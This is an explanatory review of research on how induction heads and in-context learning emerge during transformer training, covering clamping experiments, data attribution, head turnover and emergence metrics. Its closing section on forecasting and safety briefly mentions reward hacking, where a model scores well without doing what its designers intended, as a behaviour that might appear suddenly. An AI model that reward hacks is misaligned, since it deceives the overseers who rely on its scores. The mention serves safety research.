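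In-context learning appeared first and later faded. A hybrid strategy replaced it, in which the network recalled which label belonged to the character but could produce that label only if it also appeared in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. To see which strategy dominated, they swapped the labels of the two characters in the context and checked whether the network gave the swapped label or the one from training. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million sequences, and then the hybrid took over.

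Layer 2 barely changed during this switch, but the layer-1 heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. A layer-2 head that had found the label by the character before it now found it by the label's own identity. The two strategies therefore share B and C and differ in what layer 1 does.

This sharing allowed the closest thing to a test of A alone. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data with freshly shuffled labels in every sequence, which only in-context learning could solve. Training stalled, at a loss of log 2 according to slides by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues for the same work. That loss again means the network was guessing between the two labels in the context. The researchers then repeated the run with the layer-2 and output weights fixed at their final values from the earlier run, in which the hybrid had won. Only layer 1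 and the input embeddings had to be learned, and in-context learning now emerged quickly.

The previous-token part developed very slowly without a working second layer and quickly with one, which strongly supports mutual dependence. This result doesn't establish whether A is smooth, because it concerns the speed of learning and not the shape of the curve. The experiment also supplied B and C together, so we can't tell which of them had been slowing the network's learning.

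Another possible problem was that the borrowed weights came from a network that had itself gone through a period of in-context learning, which might have shaped its second layer. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, and borrowed layer-2 and output weights from different points in that run. In-context learning still emerged with weights taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training, but not with earlier or later ones. The later weights had probably become too specialised to the hybrid strategy. All these weights came from a run with the same starting weights as the network that received them, which avoided the mismatch that had made frozen weights unreliable in the 2024 experiments.

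In-context learning thus emerged more easily when the data also permitted a rival strategy. Singh and colleagues call this "strategy coopetition" because the two strategies cooperate by developing a second layer that both can use, but compete over what layer 1 attends to. When the researchers trained a network on data that only the hybrid could solve and then switched to data that permitted both strategies, in-context learning appeared briefly if they switched early and never if they switched late.

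They summarised this in an extension of the three-vector model:

$$\mathcal L=(E_a+\mu)\,E_d+\alpha\,|\mathbf a|^2\,|\mathbf d|^2$$

Here $E_a$ is the squared error of the three-vector model, and $E_d$ is the same error with $\mathbf d$ and its target replacing $\mathbf a$ and its target. In-context learning needs $\mathbf a$, the hybrid needs $\mathbf d$, and both need $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$. The last term penalises having $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf d$ at the same time. In the simulations, $\mathbf d$ had 160 entries and each of the other vectors had 20, which made the hybrid slower to learn.

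In-context learning therefore appears first, but it can only reduce the first bracket to $\mu$. If $\mu$ is above zero, improving $\mathbf d$ can still lower the loss. Once $\mathbf d$ is in place, the penalty pushes $\mathbf a$ back to zero and in-context learning disappears. If $\mu$ is zero, completing either strategy reduces the product to zero, so the faster one stays. With some random starting values, the simulated vectors did not leave the initial plateau before the simulation ended.

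According to the model, in-context learning should last if the data made it as accurate as the competing hybrid strategy. In the original data, the labelled example in the context was usually a different drawing of the character from the one to be labelled, so in-context learning had to match two images that were only similar, while the hybrid strategy only had to connect each image with a fixed label. When Singh and colleagues made the two images identical, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in 12-layer transformers with eight labelled pairs in each context. That evidence is less complete, because in-context learning fades so slowly in the larger networks that it had not fully disappeared from the comparison run either.

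## Evidence from language models and what it says about sudden gains in ability

The clamping experiments used a small synthetic task. A language model has a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, must learn many other things at the same time, and may use a previous-token head for other purposes. In the language-model studies below, researchers changed the architecture or the training data, or followed heads through saved checkpoints. They did not clamp the subcircuits one by one, so their results are less direct evidence of how the subcircuits interact.

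### Supplying the previous token through the architecture

The nearest thing to a clamp in a language model came before the 2024 explanation. Olsson and colleagues gave each attention head one extra trainable number, $\alpha$, which mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps $\alpha$ to a value between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is near 0, the key at each position describes only the preceding token, while the value still describes the token itself. A single head can then search for the token A and copy the 0 that followed it, without relying on an earlier layer. This "smeared key" supplies nearly all of subcircuit A (previous-token), so the head only has to learn B (match), C (copy) and the number $\alpha$.

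One-layer models normally show little in-context learning, but they acquired it with smeared keys. Deeper models acquired it earlier than usual, although Olsson and colleagues present smeared-key results only for one- and two-layer models.

So the lack of previous-token information holds back the rest of the circuit in a language model, as both the older two-head account and the three-subcircuit account predict. Once A is available, the induction head should improve smoothly if it is a single unit, but a plateau and a drop should remain if B and C also depend on each other. Olsson and colleagues discuss when in-context learning forms but not the shape of its rise, so their experiment tests the dependence on A but not the division between B and C.

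Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, supplied previous-token information to a one-billion-parameter model with random weights. They did this by inserting the output of a layer containing previous-token heads, taken from step 5,000 of the same model's training. They then measured prefix matching, a head's average attention to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The best head's score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The gain was small, but the heads that stood out were also among the top five at the end of ordinary training. Some heads therefore seem to start with a slight tendency to match, as in the mathematical models where attention works very weakly from the beginning. Since the model was not trained after the insertion, the experiment doesn't show how quickly B would develop.

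### Changing the reward for copying

Researchers can also change how much a working circuit would reduce the loss without changing the network. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this with a 3-million-parameter attention-only model that had two layers of eight heads and was trained on ordinary text. To find the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, they estimated how each head would respond if a given token counted slightly more in training. The tokens they found mostly belonged to repeats of earlier sequences. They then trained new models in which these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, using four models for each weight.

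Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at weight zero. They formed sooner and matched more strongly at weights two and four. Models at weight four often had three induction heads, while ordinary models had one or two.

Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. If these heads lowered the loss mainly in other ways, they should have persisted when the induction tokens had weight zero in the loss. Their decline fits the idea that A gets much of its gradient through B and C. The test isn't clean, though, because knowing the previous token also helps directly with finishing a rare word. Many of the repeats were rare words, so giving them weight zero may have removed some of the gradient for that separate use too. The intervention also changed the training signal for the whole circuit at once, so it can't show how the circuit's parts depend on one another.

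Şahin and colleagues used a similar intervention to test whether other in-context abilities need the phase change. In ordinary training, these abilities appear at the same time as the phase change, which Barez and colleagues cite as evidence for the standard account of induction heads. Şahin and colleagues' method, HAPAX (linguists' term for a word that occurs only once), ignores the loss wherever the correct next token would repeat a pair of adjacent tokens from earlier in the context. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. The model used the one-billion-parameter design from Pythia, a family of open language models.

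| Measure | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on 34 tasks that call for a new answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

By the end of training, accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 per cent lower than in the ordinary model. A third model, which ignored the same number of randomly chosen positions, scored 93.5 per cent at step 5,000, so the reduced training signal can't explain the failure to copy.

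The 34 tasks include giving Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples by chance, so the last row of the table gives results without that shortcut. In this version, 28 tasks showed a statistically significant difference, and HAPAX did better on 26 of them. Both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Accuracy was low on several tasks, and the main comparison used one set of starting weights, so the result shows whether these abilities survive at this scale, not how good they can become.

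HAPAX training had no phase change, and its one strong matching head developed gradually over 1,800 steps. Some heads also matched well without copying. Of the ten heads that matched best, six lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model. This supports treating B and C as separate parts, because a head in a language model can evidently learn one without the other. But HAPAX doesn't test whether a lack of copying delays matching, because it removes the reward for the finished circuit without supplying any of the circuit's parts.

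Şahin and colleagues also used Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. It jumped in their ordinary model too, but the jump disappeared when they used only positions where copying an earlier continuation would not give the right token. The sudden gain in in-context learning was therefore largely a gain in copying.

### Which training data matters, and when

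An abrupt change could also come from the data, if unusually helpful text happened to arrive at the right moment. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for such text in the training data of four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions to estimate how giving one training sample slightly more weight would change how well a particular head performs its function.

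Chen and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining the models. When they ignored the samples estimated to be most influential, at most a tenth of the total, induction heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating these samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had no such effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters. The models eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential samples.

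The influential samples were spread evenly over training, even though the heads formed abruptly. Chen and colleagues replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500, about 3 billion tokens into training, with influential ones from earlier or later periods. All these replacements worked better than random samples. The heads' scores still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the samples in the window. They conclude that induction heads form through "steady accumulation" and that influential samples make them form sooner.

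The even spread is weaker evidence than it seems. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary influence functions ignore when a sample appears in training. If the training text is well shuffled, influential samples will be spread evenly however the model learns. The 95 per cent result is also less surprising than it sounds. A Pythia model is trained on about 2 million tokens per update, so the remaining 5 per cent still provides about 100,000 tokens, which give a noisier estimate of the same gradient.

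The replacement experiment is more informative because it suggests that no special batch of text triggers the change, so the delay probably comes from something inside the model. Interacting subcircuits would fit this result, but so would the older explanation, in which two heads interact. Chen and colleagues' method can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures how data affects a head's own weights and leaves out effects that pass through earlier heads. An interaction between A and B would work through those effects.

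In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model and gave repeated patterns extra weight at different times. Doing this as the circuit began to form sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more than doing it earlier. This is compatible with the replacement experiment, because the same text could be useful whichever part of the data it came from and still have more effect at one stage of learning than at another.

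The three-factor product model doesn't predict this on its own. Doubling its loss weight for part of the plateau doubles the learning speed for that period, which saves the same amount of time whether it happens early or late. Something else must make the later period different in a language model. The circuit may depend on token representations that the model has to learn first, or the extra weight may interfere with other early learning. Lee and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

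### The function stays while the heads change

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined up to ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct position at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position.

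Such heads had appeared by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo, and were already present at OLMoE's first published checkpoint, at 20 billion. But the set of heads changed considerably by the end of training. Only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final set were in both, and this share stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times, while OLMo gained heads without losing any.

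Some heads still contributed after they stopped looking like induction heads. Xu switched off groups of heads and measured accuracy on a synthetic induction task. Removing the early Pythia heads that later lost the induction pattern lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first appeared, but had no effect by the end of training. One of the OLMoE heads that lost the pattern still contributed 3.1 points at the end. It had begun attending to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after that copy, which is apparently another useful step in finding the match.

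Xu observed circuits but did not test what delays them. The measure Xu used covers attention but not copying. The checkpoints chosen for tracking Pythia's heads include none between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, so the data can't show how abruptly the heads formed. Xu also used only one training run per model, so chance may have determined which heads faded. The study does show turnover among heads, which the small mathematical models leave out. Their single number for matching can describe the whole network's ability even as the individual heads responsible for it form and fade.

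### Training time, model size and the choice of metric

People use "sudden" to describe both a rapid change during the training of a single model and a large difference between smaller and larger models after training. The interacting-subcircuits explanation is about the rapid change during training.

A sudden change during training doesn't have to produce a jump in ability between model sizes, as induction heads show. Olsson and colleagues' models with at least two layers went through the change at similar points in training and ended up with nearly the same gain. A plot of the final gain against model size would show a step between one layer and two, then an almost flat line up to 13 billion parameters. A sudden change during training could still produce a jump between sizes, for instance if the smaller models stopped training before the change and the larger ones after it. But a jump between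 sizes doesn't by itself imply that any model had a plateau during training.

A jump can also come from how an ability is scored. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many apparent jumps between model sizes come from metrics that give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right. If its accuracy on each token rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its score on the whole answer goes from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent, so steady improvement looks like a sudden gain. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the gains became much more gradual.

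Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some jumps remain even under continuous metrics. On several tasks, models performed at chance until their overall training loss fell below a certain level. The scoring explanation therefore accounts for some jumps but not others, so each case needs checking.

This objection doesn't explain the induction bump, because Olsson and colleagues saw the bump in the loss, which falls with every small rise in the probability of the right token. Singh and colleagues also saw their plateau and drop in the loss. The objection applies more to counts of heads above a threshold, such as Xu's, because a head can cross the threshold after a long, gradual rise.

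A smooth curve can also hide sudden changes inside a network. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, trained small transformers on a task where they had to infer from examples which of three hidden rules determined the labels. With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three jumps, to about 35, 75 and 100 per cent, and the attention patterns changed at each jump. With several heads, the circuits still changed abruptly, but accuracy rose more smoothly because different heads specialised in different circuits in parallel. A language model has many more heads, so a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that nothing inside it changed suddenly.

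### What this offers forecasting and safety

Olsson and colleagues gave safety as one reason to study the phase change. They worried that dangerous behaviour could also appear abruptly, such as reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Sudden changes from one scale to the next would leave researchers and society less time to prepare. They hoped that studying one sudden change closely would provide lessons about other such changes. Musat and colleagues write that how language models acquire skills is still "mostly unpredictable", and that this creates safety problems.

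Singh and colleagues (2024) found that each subcircuit they isolated was learned much faster than the full circuit. They suggest that researchers could measure how a change in the data affects the separate subcircuits, and so "may be able to predict network behavior" without waiting for a phase change. This would be useful for comparing training sets for a large model, when a full run on each would cost too much.

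Such a test might show which data would slow the circuit's formation, but not necessarily when the change will come. In the three-factor product model, starting ten times closer to zero makes learning all three parts together take about ten times longer, but hardly changes the time needed to learn one part on its own. The length of the plateau therefore can't be predicted from the time a single part takes, because it depends on how weak all the parts are at the start. A forecaster would need to know those starting values and how the parts combine.

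The present evidence is far from enough to forecast when induction heads will appear in a language model. Singh and colleagues found that more labels made copying harder in their small task, and they conjecture that a larger vocabulary may delay induction heads in a language model. But their experiments used only a handful of labels, and even then the delay was inconsistent. A larger vocabulary also splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which changes how often pairs of tokens repeat and so how much the model gains from copying. None of the language-model studies above tested the conjecture by varying vocabulary size.

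Small models may be a more practical guide. Chen and colleagues generated artificial training text from repetitive patterns in the most influential samples for the 14-million-parameter model. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10 to 16 per cent in models of all four sizes. In the largest model, it worked better than text based on that model's own influential samples. A small model can therefore help predict which data will speed up the formation of a circuit in a model about ten times larger. This works for induction heads because both models learn the same mechanism, but a small model can't be used to predict an ability that it never develops.

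Xu's study measures how many independent directions a head's outputs use across many inputs, a possible warning sign that requires less knowledge of the circuit. In Pythia's strongest induction head, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 by about 0.5 billion tokens. The head was still far below the induction threshold at 1.1 billion tokens and had passed it by 6.3 billion. In all ten final induction heads that Xu lists, the number rose before induction did or at the same checkpoint. However, it also rises in heads that go on to do something else, so it can indicate that a head is specialising but not what it will specialise in.

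The main obstacle to forecasting from the subcircuits themselves is that researchers have to know them in advance. Singh and colleagues could clamp the match only because they already knew where a finished induction head attends. Even for induction, the parts can differ between models. Olsson and colleagues report signs of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which an early head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes that copy's position to a later head, which attends to the token after it. A forecaster who watched only for previous-token heads could miss this mechanism. For reward hacking, researchers would first have to identify the parts, usually by analyzing a model that already reward hacks.
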